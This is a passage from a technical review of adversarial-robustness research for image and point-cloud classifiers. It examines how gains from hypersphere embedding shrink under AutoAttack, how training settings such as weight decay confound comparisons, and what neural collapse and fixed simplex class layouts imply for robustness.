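As the scale rises from 1 to 15, clean accuracy falls and PGD accuracy rises. Raising it further to 20 lowers both, clean accuracy by 7.2 points and PGD accuracy by 4.5. Margins above 0.2 also reduce both. The paper describes all these settings as different trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness, but that is true only for scales up to 15. HE therefore needs careful tuning, and with a scale of 1 it did worse under PGD-20 than TRADES alone.

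The effect of the scale $s$ is hard to interpret if the test attack always used unscaled cosines. The attack then had the same scale as the training loss for the network trained with $s=1$, so this network faced the equivalent of the adaptive attack. As $s$ increases, the mismatch between the two scales grows. The rise from 50.33% to 62.02% may therefore come partly from a less suitable attack and partly from better training. The mismatch cannot be the only influence, because accuracy falls again at $s=20$, where the mismatch is largest.

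The comparison between margins is cleaner because those networks were all trained with $s=15$. A margin of 0.2 added 1.7 points to TRADES under PGD-20 and 0.4 points to PGD-AT. But the best margin under unscaled PGD may not be the best under a stronger attack. Pang and colleagues' main results use the settings that had the highest PGD-20 accuracy in these tests, which may have favored HE in the main comparison.

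"Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding" reports results under the adaptive attack only for PGD-AT with HE, and one NeurIPS reviewer asked for them on the other methods too. The paper's highest robust accuracy, 62.02% for TRADES with HE, and its gains for fast and free adversarial training were measured with the usual PGD attack.

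## What gain was left against strong baselines?

The small logits that weaken PGD against HE matter less to AutoAttack, because its targeted attack optimizes a ratio of logit differences that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. Pang and colleagues used PGD-AT with HE to train a WRN-34-10, the architecture of their main experiments, and a WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide. The wider network kept 53.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, which they called the state of the art for training without additional data. That was correct by the rankings of the time, but the lead was a fraction of a point, compared with gains of five to six points under PGD.

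The closest competitor was a network by Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020), from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. Their method stops each training attack soon after it succeeds. A version of PGD-AT by Rice and colleagues (2020) and TRADES were close behind. Rice and colleagues had found that accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines, so they ended the training early. The public leaderboard RobustBench confirms the architecture and perturbation budget of four of the five networks:

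| Training | Architecture | Budget | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with HE | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 (assumed) | 86.25 | 53.16 |
| Training attacks stopped early | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 84.52 | 53.51 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| PGD-AT with HE | WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | 85.14 | 53.74 |
| PGD-AT, training ended early | WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | 85.34 | 53.42 |

On the narrower architecture, HE leads TRADES by 0.08 points but trails Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues' network by 0.35. The wider HE network leads theirs by 0.23 points but is twice as wide. It also leads Rice and colleagues' network, which shares its architecture, by 0.32 points. The TRADES network faced a slightly easier test, because a budget of 0.031 allows a change of 7.9 levels instead of 8. This difference can matter when the gaps between networks are so small. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*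 (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) retrained TRADES for both budgets and measured averages of 54.28% at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255.

### What a third of a point can mean

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the lead of 0.32 points over Rice and colleagues' network is 32 images. If these images are a random sample of all the photographs the network might face, the standard error of an accuracy of 53.74% is

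$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5374\times 0.4626}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0050,$$

or half a percentage point. The true accuracy could easily be one point higher or lower.

Both networks are tested on the same images, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Only images on which exactly one network withstands the attack affect the difference between them. If there are $N$ such images, chance alone produces a difference of about $\sqrt N$. For $N = 1{,}000$, that is about 32 images, as large as HE's entire lead. The lead would pass the usual 5% significance test only if $N$ were below about 270, and two separately trained networks probably disagree on far more images than that.

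Training adds more randomness, because each run starts from different weights and sees the images in a different order. When Pang and colleagues trained TRADES five times for each budget, the AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 0.10 points at 8/255 and 0.24 points at 0.031. Each row of the table above comes from a single network. With a standard deviation of 0.24, two runs of the same method commonly differ by a third of a point.

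The lead is therefore not evidence that HE is better than early stopping. It suggests that HE was about as robust as the best recipes of 2020, and it is hard to reconcile with HE having an advantage of several points.

Pang and colleagues ran a second benchmark attack, RayS, which uses only the predicted label and so is unaffected by the size of logits or gradients. The two HE networks had 57.8% and 59.0% accuracy under this attack. Because RayS takes a lot of computation, they used only 1,000 images, which raises the standard error to about 1.6 points. *Bag of Tricks* reports a higher RayS accuracy, 60.07%, for a WRN-34-10 without HE. Even the larger gap, 2.3 points, is too small to show that HE does harm, and the two tests may have used different settings, but the RayS results show no sign of a gain.

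### The missing control

Even a clear lead over Rice and colleagues would not have shown that HE caused it, because the networks used different training recipes. Both HE networks used a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, which shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at every update and keeps them from growing large. The HE paper gives no AutoAttack score for the same recipe without HE, so the contributions of HE and the recipe can't be separated.

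The choice of weight decay turns out to matter a great deal. For *Bag of Tricks*, Pang and four of the other HE authors compared the settings of more than twenty earlier papers. They found three common values of weight decay, often chosen without comment. They then trained networks by PGD-AT with each value and changed nothing else:

| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, clean (%) | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack (%) | WRN-34-20, clean (%) | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack (%) |
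|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 85.87 | 46.43 | 86.21 | 47.58 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 86.14 | 48.72 | 86.73 | 49.03 |
| $5\times10^{-4}$ | 86.07 | 52.19 | 86.97 | 53.26 |

Robust accuracy rises by almost six points from the lowest weight decay to the highest, while clean accuracy changes by less than one, so anyone who tuned weight decay on clean images would have missed the effect. With low weight decay, the network learns faster but starts to overfit sooner. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the difference, because the higher value still gave better robustness when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate early, before overfitting began.

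The same comparison of settings shows that the group's own experiments with the MMC loss used $1\times10^{-4}$, the least favorable of the three values. The adversarially trained MMC network may therefore have ranked low because of its training settings as well as its loss.

Other routine training choices also affected robustness. With the learning rate held fixed, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 cut the WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 50.17%, and raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the loss. Replacing the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.19% to 46.52%. In one setting, stopping the training attacks early, as Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues do, raised clean accuracy from 86.07% to 88.81% and left PGD-10 accuracy almost unchanged at 56.41%. However, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy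 to 49.81%, a drop that testing with PGD alone would have missed.

The rows with a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$ are the nearest available control for HE. HE gains 1.0 point over them on the WRN-34-10 and 0.5 points on the WRN-34-20, where its clean accuracy is 1.8 points lower. The match is imperfect because the *Bag of Tricks* networks trained for 110 epochs, with the learning rate dropping at epochs 100 and 105, later than in the main HE experiments. Pang and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. The HE paper does not separately describe the schedule for the networks it evaluated with AutoAttack.

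Simpler changes work about as well as HE. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the true class below 1, so the network is not trained toward complete certainty. At a strength of 0.2, it raised the WRN-34-10 from 52.19% to 53.00%, close to HE's 53.16%. On the WRN-34-20, mild label smoothing and a smoother activation function gave 53.66%, compared with HE's 53.74%.

TRADES gained even more from better training settings. A retrained WRN-34-10 reached 51.54% with the original weight decay of $2\times10^{-4}$ and 53.80% with $5\times10^{-4}$. The higher value averaged 53.94% over five runs, so ordinary TRADES on the narrower network slightly outscored HE on the wider one. A WRN-34-20 trained the same way reached 54.39%. The paper attributes the improvement over the published TRADES network to weight decay alone, but on the project's code page Pang and colleagues also list a longer schedule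 of 110 epochs, up from 76.

Weight decay and HE may also have overlapping effects. In an ordinary last layer, weight decay limits the logits by keeping the class weights small, while HE limits them by normalization. If part of HE's benefit comes from limiting logit growth, that benefit should be larger when weight decay is low. The main HE experiments may have used low weight decay, since Pang and colleagues largely adapted public code, including that of TRADES. Training networks with and without HE at each of two weight decays, and evaluating all four with AutoAttack, would test this.

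### Comparisons by other groups

Two other groups have published AutoAttack results with and without HE. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 by TRADES on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Fakorede and colleagues used both PGD-AT and TRADES, with a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The changes when HE is added, in percentage points, are:

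| Source | Data and training | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, TRADES | +6.2 | −0.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | SVHN, TRADES | +6.0 | +1.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, TRADES | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | +3.4 | −0.2 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, TRADES | +4.9 | −1.0 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | +2.9 | −0.3 |
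| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, TRADES | +2.8 | −0.6 |

HE improves accuracy in all seven comparisons under PGD but in only one under AutoAttack, where it lowers accuracy by 0.3 points on average. Most of the individual changes are within the noise of single runs, but if HE really added a point or more, most of them should be positive.

Another test by Xu and colleagues confirms that HE's gain depends on the attack's loss. When they replaced PGD's cross-entropy loss with the gap between two logits, HE's 6.2-point gain on the CIFAR-10 networks became a 0.6-point drop, and on CIFAR-100 HE showed a 1.6-point drop. They suspect that HE's PGD results reflect how unstable PGD is when the logits change scale.

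Neither set of comparisons is ideal. Both groups were presenting their own methods and had little reason to tune HE, so they used the original scale and margin on every data set. Several of Fakorede and colleagues' clean and PGD figures for CIFAR-10 match those in the HE paper to the second decimal. They may have copied these figures, in which case the rows with and without HE may not come from matched runs. The CIFAR-100 figures cannot have come from the HE paper, which has no experiments on that data set, and they show an effect in the same direction.

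The results also vary between laboratories by more than HE's apparent gain. For a WRN-34-10 trained by PGD-AT without HE, *Bag of Tricks* reports 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, Fakorede and colleagues report 51.80%, and Xu and colleagues report 51.02%. With HE, the original paper reports 53.16%, while Fakorede and colleagues report 51.65%.

### Can HE add to other methods?

Xu and colleagues argue that a classifier that uses only angles loses the information carried by the vectors' lengths. Their method therefore classifies with the ordinary logits and adds the HE loss to the training loss with a weight of 0.2. It uses the cosines to generate the training attacks.

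They combined this with four forms of adversarial training, on two architectures and both CIFAR datasets. AutoAttack accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 cases, and the average change over all 16 was a gain of 0.24 points. With TRADES, accuracy rose in every case, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, while with plain PGD-AT it rose in two cases and fell in two. This is a better record than HE's own, but the effect is still small.

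Their tests of the scale $s$ show again how much accuracy under a cosine-based attack can differ from accuracy under AutoAttack. As they raised $s$ from 10 to 60, accuracy under their own PGD attack on cosines rose from 53.34% to 58.47%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.05% to 49.06%.

Fakorede and colleagues went the other way and built entirely on angles. Their method, angular-AT, drops HE's margin and adds two penalties:

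$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{HE}}(x',y)+0.55\,\theta_y'^{\,2}+0.48\,\ell_{\mathrm{sep}}.$$

Here $\theta'_y$ is the angle, in radians, between the feature of the attacked image and the direction of its true class. The term $\ell_{\mathrm{sep}}$ is the penalty that spreads the class directions apart. They averaged four runs of each version of the loss on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10, with these accuracies in percent:

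| Loss | PGD-500 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| HE without a margin | 62.34 | 50.97 |
| With the separation penalty | 63.37 | 51.15 |
| With the angle penalty | 61.52 | 53.10 |
| With both penalties | 63.28 | 52.69 |

The angle penalty raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.1 points, well beyond the 0.2 to 0.3 point variation between runs, but lowers accuracy under PGD. It closely resembles the MMC loss. Both penalize the squared distance from a feature to its class center and keep pulling the feature toward that center after the network has become confident. Unlike MMC, the angle penalty measures the distance along the sphere and lets the centers move.

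Spreading the class directions helps much less, and when combined with the angle penalty, it lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 points. So the max-Mahalanobis idea seems to help here by pulling attacked images toward a center, not by spacing the centers widely.

Angular-AT's results are modest against methods without HE. With both penalties, it scored 0.9 points above Fakorede and colleagues' PGD-AT baseline and 0.4 points below their TRADES baseline. With only the angle penalty, it matched TRADES. All of these scored below the TRADES networks retrained for *Bag of Tricks*. Fakorede and colleagues also tried several weights for the two penalties and kept the best, an advantage the baselines may not have had.

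Angular-AT's best case was CIFAR-100, where it led TRADES by 0.7 points. It reached 25.32%, compared with 24.65% for TRADES and 23.89% for PGD-AT.

Adversarial weight perturbation could in principle also be combined with HE, since HE changes only the last layer and the loss. Weight perturbation alters the network's weights as well as the images during training, because networks whose loss changes little when their weights change tend to be more robust on new images. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) groups both methods among those that act on a network's weights. On a WRN-34-10 without extra images, RobustBench lists weight perturbation at 56.17%, three points above HE. The leaderboard's only HE entry uses neither weight perturbation nor extra images, so it doesn't show whether the gains would add up.

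### The leaderboard in 2026

As of April 2026, HE ranked 62nd on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for a budget of 8/255, directly below the retrained TRADES network from *Bag of Tricks*. The list orders entries by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, which can be lower than the AutoAttack score:

| Rank | Architecture | Synthetic images in training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Best known attack (%) |
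|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| 2 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | As in the network it modifies | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 | 71.59 |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 |
| 61 | WRN-34-20, retrained TRADES | None | 86.43 | 54.39 | 54.39 |
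| 62 | WRN-34-20 with HE | None | 85.14 | 53.74 | 53.74 |

MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network. The resulting network has the highest AutoAttack score, but an attack adapted to the new operation lowered its score by 2.2 points and moved it to second place.

The leading networks are much larger than those of 2020, and they train on images from generative models in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Size alone does not explain their lead, since a small PreActResNet-18 on RobustBench reached 58.50% with 100 million synthetic images, almost five points more than the WRN-34-20 with HE. The quality of the images seems to matter too. A WRN-28-10 from 2021 reached 63.38% with 100 million synthetic images, while one from 2023 reached 67.31% with 20 million from better diffusion models, though their training recipes also differed. Tianyu Pang and Chao Du, who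 developed MM-LDA with a third researcher, also contributed to the 2023 work, which produced the fifth-place network as well.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of synthetic images more directly. They trained the same vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolutions, with different mixtures of real and generated images. It kept 56.85% accuracy under PGD-40 when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 73.77% when trained with nine generated images for every real one. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. A larger transformer, trained for 10,000 epochs, reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack score is higher than that of the first-place network on the April list, which does not include the larger transformer.

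These gains fit Schmidt and colleagues' suspicion that CIFAR-10 is too small for robust training. Generating more images has worked far better than using the MMC loss to pack the features of existing images together.

Better training has also surpassed HE without extra images. On RobustBench, the best WRN-34-10 trained without them has 58.04% robust accuracy, and the best such WRN-34-20 has 58.09%, more than four points above HE on the same architecture.

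No other title or note on the list mentions hypersphere embedding, though other entries may still use it, because the notes rarely describe the last layer. Wu and colleagues describe their recipe more fully. It closely follows the 2023 work that used better diffusion models, and it combines TRADES, label smoothing, a running average of the weights and synthetic images with a standard transformer. They do not mention normalized features or angular margins.

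## Do networks reach the same geometry without being forced to?

The strongest training recipes use an ordinary last layer, which can still end up with the geometry that MM-LDA and MMC impose. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that softmax cross-entropy produces this geometry if training continues long enough, an effect they called neural collapse.

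### Four properties

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image collections, from MNIST to ImageNet. They continued long after the networks labeled practically every training image correctly. The training error can't fall any further in this phase, but the loss can, and four things happen in the last layer:

1. The training features of each class draw together at the class mean.
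2. The class means, measured from their overall average, approach equal lengths. With $L$ classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(L-1)$.
3. The last layer's weight vectors line up with these class means, up to a common scale.
4. The network's answer increasingly matches the class with the nearest mean.

The measure for the first property is

$$\frac1L\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

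Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their own class means, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around their average. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ only along directions in which the class means differ. The measure therefore compares the spread of the clusters with the distance between them only along these directions, which span at most nine dimensions when there are ten classes.

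This weakens the 2020 argument that softmax losses scatter features. Long training with cross-entropy makes the clusters very tight compared with the gaps between them in the dimensions that separate the classes, even though the loss doesn't control feature density directly.

### The same arrangement as the max-Mahalanobis centers

Mathematicians call the limiting arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. Its standard form consists of the $L$ columns of

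$$M^\star=\sqrt{\frac{L}{L-1}}\Big(I-\frac1L\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Multiplying $M^\star$ by its own transpose gives all the inner products at once:

$$M^{\star\top}M^\star=\frac{L}{L-1}\Big(I-\frac1L\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big).$$

The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are $-1/(L-1)$. The max-Mahalanobis centers have the same inner products multiplied by $C$, the squared length of each center. Two sets of vectors with equal inner products can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the two arrangements are identical up to orientation and scale. For three classes, the first column of $M^\star$ is $(0.82,-0.41,-0.41)$, and the three columns are 120 degrees apart, as in the triangle built by hand for MM-LDA.

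The theory behind the two is also nearly the same. Papyan and colleagues consider a designer who chooses $L$ class means of length at most 1, knowing that Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ will be added to every feature. As the noise shrinks, the closest pair of means causes almost all the errors. If that pair is $2d$ apart, the error rate falls roughly like $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the designer should make $d$ as large as possible. Theorem 3 of the MM-LDA paper gives the maximum for unit length, $d^2=L/(2(L-1))$. Half of that, $L/(4(L-1))$, is the optimal error exponent in Papyan and colleagues' Theorem 5.

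Papyan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier suggestion that this arrangement solves a relevant optimization problem, although the MM-LDA paper had suggested this two years earlier.

Much of the later theory uses the unconstrained features model, a simplification that treats the features as free variables instead of network outputs. For several common losses, collapse is the best solution in this model. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove conditions under which the features of an actual trained network draw together. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the optimality result to two widely used architectures. The MMC loss therefore imposes an arrangement that cross-entropy already favors, although MMC also fixes its orientation and scale.

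### Collapsed networks are still easy to fool

Papyan and colleagues expected collapse to make networks more robust, because a last layer with this symmetry amplifies all directions between classes equally. They used DeepFool to attack 100 test images per network. From the first epoch with zero training error to the end of training, the smallest change that altered the predicted label grew by a median of 0.025 times the norm of the image.

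The average increase was ten times as large, 0.245, so a few networks must have improved enormously. An ordinary network that withstands changes of that size would be surprising, so DeepFool may have failed on some of these images. The comparison uses only this attack. The theoretical argument also covers only the last layer, while an attacker's change passes through the whole network.

*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested collapsed networks with PGD. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, then attacked the training images with ten PGD steps at the usual budget of 8/255. The attack caused the networks to mislabel every image they had labeled correctly. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the collapse.

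Su and colleagues found that untargeted PGD moved features close to the direction of another class's mean, which they named "cluster leaping". The attack only raises the loss for the true class, so it could have left the features anywhere outside that class's region. The angle between an attacked feature and the nearby class mean was small compared with the 96 degrees between class means, though the lengths of the attacked features varied.

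They also ran a targeted attack that pushed images of each class toward the next class in the list, and it succeeded on every image. The class means of the attacked features were again separated by almost equal angles, but their lengths were unequal and the features clustered less tightly around them.

If such a network's class means have length 10, as in MMC, any two are 14.9 apart. A perturbation within 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74, so if it moves a feature from one mean to another, the feature moves at least 8.6 times as far as the image. The robustness guarantee for fixed centers requires this factor to stay below 4.3.

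The features of these training images were near their class means, and the means were as far apart as possible. PGD still fooled the network on every image, so maximal separation of the training features is not enough for robustness. This is clearer evidence than MMC's failure, because plain PGD worked without first having to fix a vanishing gradient. The gradient probably did not vanish here because ordinary training usually ends with much smaller logit gaps than MMC's.

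*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of test images don't collapse the way those of training images do. In several settings, more collapse on the training data was associated with worse test performance.

Su and colleagues did find some resistance in the earlier layers of ordinary networks. They classified images by the nearest class mean in an early layer, and this classifier was about 40% accurate on adversarial examples that fooled the complete network. But PGD had optimized those examples to fool the last layer. An adaptive attack on the early-layer classifier would probably lower its accuracy, and Su and colleagues do not report one.

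*CCAR* (2026) argues that the simplex arrangement is a weakness because it spreads the information about each class over all dimensions. Its method instead gives groups of dimensions separate roles, which should leave nearly empty regions between classes to absorb perturbations. This argument is also about feature space, so it too depends on how far a change in the pixels can move a feature.

### What adversarial training does to the geometry

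Su and colleagues also trained the same two architectures with PGD-AT for 400 epochs, until they classified all clean and attacked training images correctly. The features of both clean and attacked images collapsed. Their class means formed the same arrangement, and the angle between the two sets of means shrank toward zero, although the attacked features stayed more spread out. PGD-AT therefore prevents the leap, at least on training images, by keeping attacked features near their own class mean.

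TRADES networks fitted the training data as well as PGD-AT networks did, and both parts of the TRADES loss approached zero, but their features did not collapse. The measured spread was about ten times that of the PGD-AT networks for both clean and attacked images, and the class means did not approach the simplex arrangement.

| Training | Clean training images | Attacked training images | Robust network |
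|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Collapse | Leap toward other classes | No |
| PGD-AT | Collapse | Collapse near the same class means | Yes |
| TRADES | No collapse | No collapse | Yes |

Collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. TRADES networks are about as robust as PGD-AT networks in standard tests, so their looser features do not seem to be a serious disadvantage. It is unclear why the two methods produce different features. Su and colleagues note that the unconstrained features model can't easily explain this, because the model contains no images that an attacker could change.

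The collapse under PGD-AT also occurs mostly on training images. On test images, Su and colleagues found even less collapse after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Rice and colleagues found that robust test accuracy peaks early in training, so the most robust version of a PGD-AT network is probably one that has not fully collapsed.

### Fixing the arrangement again

After neural collapse was discovered, several groups reasoned that a network might as well start with the final arrangement, so they fixed the last layer's weights to a simplex and trained only the feature extractor, as MM-LDA had done in 2018. They usually wanted to save parameters or handle rare classes, and none aimed for robustness. A recent example is *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026), which applies the approach to radar images when new classes arrive with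 only a few examples each. The paper also cites the objection that practical networks rarely collapse perfectly without extra regularization.

A fixed simplex has an arbitrary orientation, and the feature extractor has to turn its features to match. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, let the simplex turn instead. At each training step, their method takes a running average of the class means and looks for the rotation $U$ that brings the simplex closest to them:

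$$\min_{U^\top U=I}\;\big\|\tilde H-U\tilde M\big\|_F^2+\frac{\delta}{2}\big\|U-U_{\mathrm{prev}}\big\|_F^2.$$

The columns of $\tilde H$ are the centered class means, $\tilde M$ is the standard simplex, and both have total size 1. The second term keeps the solution near the previous one, because several rotations can fit equally well and jumping between them would destabilize training. The method then uses the rotated simplex as the last layer's weights. It also normalizes the features and multiplies the logits by 5, so its loss resembles hypersphere embedding with a scale of 5 and no margin.

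Markou and colleagues compared this with learned weights and with a fixed simplex. These are median test accuracies from five runs, in percent:

| Data and network | Epoch | Learned weights | Fixed simplex | Nearest simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 50 | 86.70 | 70.99 | 88.30 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 200 | 90.34 | 72.48 | 90.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 50 | 45.91 | 45.37 | 48.38 |
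| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 200 | 51.29 | 48.03 | 50.52 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 52.64 | 58.85 | 63.40 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 200 | 60.02 | 61.47 | 65.36 |

The nearest simplex speeds up training, but the early lead often disappears. On CIFAR-100, learned weights had overtaken it by epoch 200. On ImageNet, Markou and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a network with learned weights reached 65.5% accuracy after 350 epochs, about the same as the nearest simplex after 200. Training is also more stable with the nearest simplex than with a fixed one. The five CIFAR-10 runs with a fixed simplex ended between 56.9% and 90.5%, while those with the nearest simplex ended between 90.6% and 91.5%. Markou and colleagues make no claim about robustness, and their main experiments include no attacks.

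### A simplex defense for point clouds

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) claim robustness in *3D-ANC* for networks that recognize objects from point clouds. A point cloud is a set of positions in space, such as those a laser scanner records. An attacker can move, add or delete points. The defense replaces the last layer with a simplex of class vectors that can rotate during training. One loss term pulls each feature toward its class vector. Another pulls it toward the mean of its class's features and pushes it away from the nearest wrong class's mean. Training uses only clean data.

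Huang and colleagues tested three networks on ModelNet40, a dataset of objects in 40 categories, with nine untargeted attacks. Five attacks were standard, and four were designed to preserve the object's shape. The researchers compared their defense with undefended networks and seven other defenses. With their defense, DGCNN's average accuracy under the five standard attacks rose from 27.2% to 80.9%, and its clean accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.9%.

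Since an average says little about the worst case, the next table adds the lowest accuracy under any of the nine:

| Accuracy (%) | PointNet | DGCNN | Point Cloud Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-ANC, average of five attacks | 78.8 | 80.9 | 77.3 |
| Best other defense, average of five | 47.9 | 46.9 | 61.5 |
| 3D-ANC, lowest of nine | 53.0 | 28.4 | 24.6 |
| Best other defense, lowest of nine | 23.5 | 19.5 | 33.9 |

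By this stricter standard, 3D-ANC still leads on two of the networks but trails on the third.

On PointNet, the fixed simplex alone accounts for 38.1 of the 39.3 points gained under the standard attacks, but Huang and colleagues report no adaptive attack. One would be useful because PGD completely fooled Su and colleagues' image networks, which had reached the same geometry, and because MMC looked robust until Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by targeting each wrong class center in turn. Most of the nine attacks build on the Carlini–Wagner method, whose loss works better against overconfident networks than cross-entropy does, so the gain may not have the same cause as MMC's apparent robustness. An obvious next test would be an attack that minimizes the distance to each wrong class vector.

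3D-ANC also deletes outlying points before it classifies an object. An adaptive attack would have to account for this step, for example by keeping moved points close to their neighbors. On an undefended PointNet, deleting outliers alone raised accuracy under one gradient attack from 1.6% to 23.6%. The ablation tests do not separate the effect of deleting outliers from that of the simplex.

The adversarial training baseline was weak too. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary network on clean objects mixed with examples from a single attack, much like the baseline in the 2018 MM-LDA paper. This training did worse than no defense on two of the three networks.

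### Class vectors from a language model

Simplex arrangements place all classes equally far apart, so they contain no information about a class missing from training. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train robust networks to recognize such classes. The Tsinghua group, which has no members in common with Pang's, took its fixed class vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a tiger" into a vector, and related words get similar vectors. A network trained to place images of lions near the vector for "lion" may therefore place images of tigers near the vector for "tiger" without having seen any.

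These vectors worked badly in adversarial training when used directly, because they are crowded together. The average cosine between the vectors for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 was 0.70 to 0.78, depending on the version of CLIP, compared with $-1/99$ (about −0.01) for max-Mahalanobis centers. Li and colleagues spread the vectors out by measuring each one's angle from their common center and scaling up all the angles by the same factor until the largest was 90 degrees. This lowered the average cosine to about 0.2 and kept related classes close together.

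A network trained on CIFAR-100 with the spread-out vectors was almost as accurate under PGD-20 as one with max-Mahalanobis centers. An average cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, compared with 90.6 degrees for the best arrangement. Severe crowding clearly hurts, but the last few degrees of separation seem to matter little.

The training loss is cross-entropy on the cosines between the attacked image's feature and the fixed vectors, plus a term that keeps clean and attacked features similar. Li and colleagues first tried maximizing the cosine with the correct vector, which is closer to MMC. Switching to cross-entropy lowered that cosine from 0.455 to 0.205 on average but raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 32.71% to 37.69%. Pulling features tightly toward their centers therefore hurt robustness in this case, contrary to the reasoning behind MMC.

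To test unseen classes, Li and colleagues drew five at a time and had the network choose among them. The baselines were earlier robust methods that had seen one example image per class, while their own method saw only the class name. The accuracies at 8/255, in percent, were:

| Data and method | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, AQ | 54.31 | 30.41 | 30.14 | 27.09 |
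| CIFAR-FS, GR | 45.27 | 38.03 | 37.00 | Not tested |
| CIFAR-FS, text vectors | 55.60 | 40.12 | 37.35 | 36.45 |
| MiniImageNet, AQ | 39.17 | 20.95 | 19.33 | 17.85 |
| MiniImageNet, GR | 36.14 | 27.57 | 26.61 | Not tested |
| MiniImageNet, text vectors | 46.97 | 29.27 | 27.91 | 25.24 |

The gain over AQ persists under AutoAttack. Against GR, the stronger baseline, the lead on CIFAR-FS shrinks from 2.1 points under PGD-20 to 0.4 under the Carlini–Wagner loss, and GR has no released code to test under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy is also low in absolute terms. The AutoAttack result on MiniImageNet is only about five points above the 20% that a classifier would score under any attack by always giving the same answer.

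Li and colleagues report no adaptive attack. Their network is less likely than MMC was to fail completely under one, because it relies on ordinary adversarial training and AutoAttack left most of its measured robustness intact. But their loss uses unscaled cosines, as the attack in the published version of hypersphere embedding does, and a small scale can misdirect PGD. They chose this scale from PGD-20 results and give no AutoAttack results for the other scales.

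The same caution applies to their largest experiment. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet, tested them on ten other datasets, and compared them with TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP's image network. On STL10, which has ten classes, accuracy under perturbations of 8/255 was 49.41% with text vectors and 1.66% with TeCoA. However, TeCoA's designers had demonstrated it only for perturbations of 1/255, and this comparison used only one attack, PGD-20.
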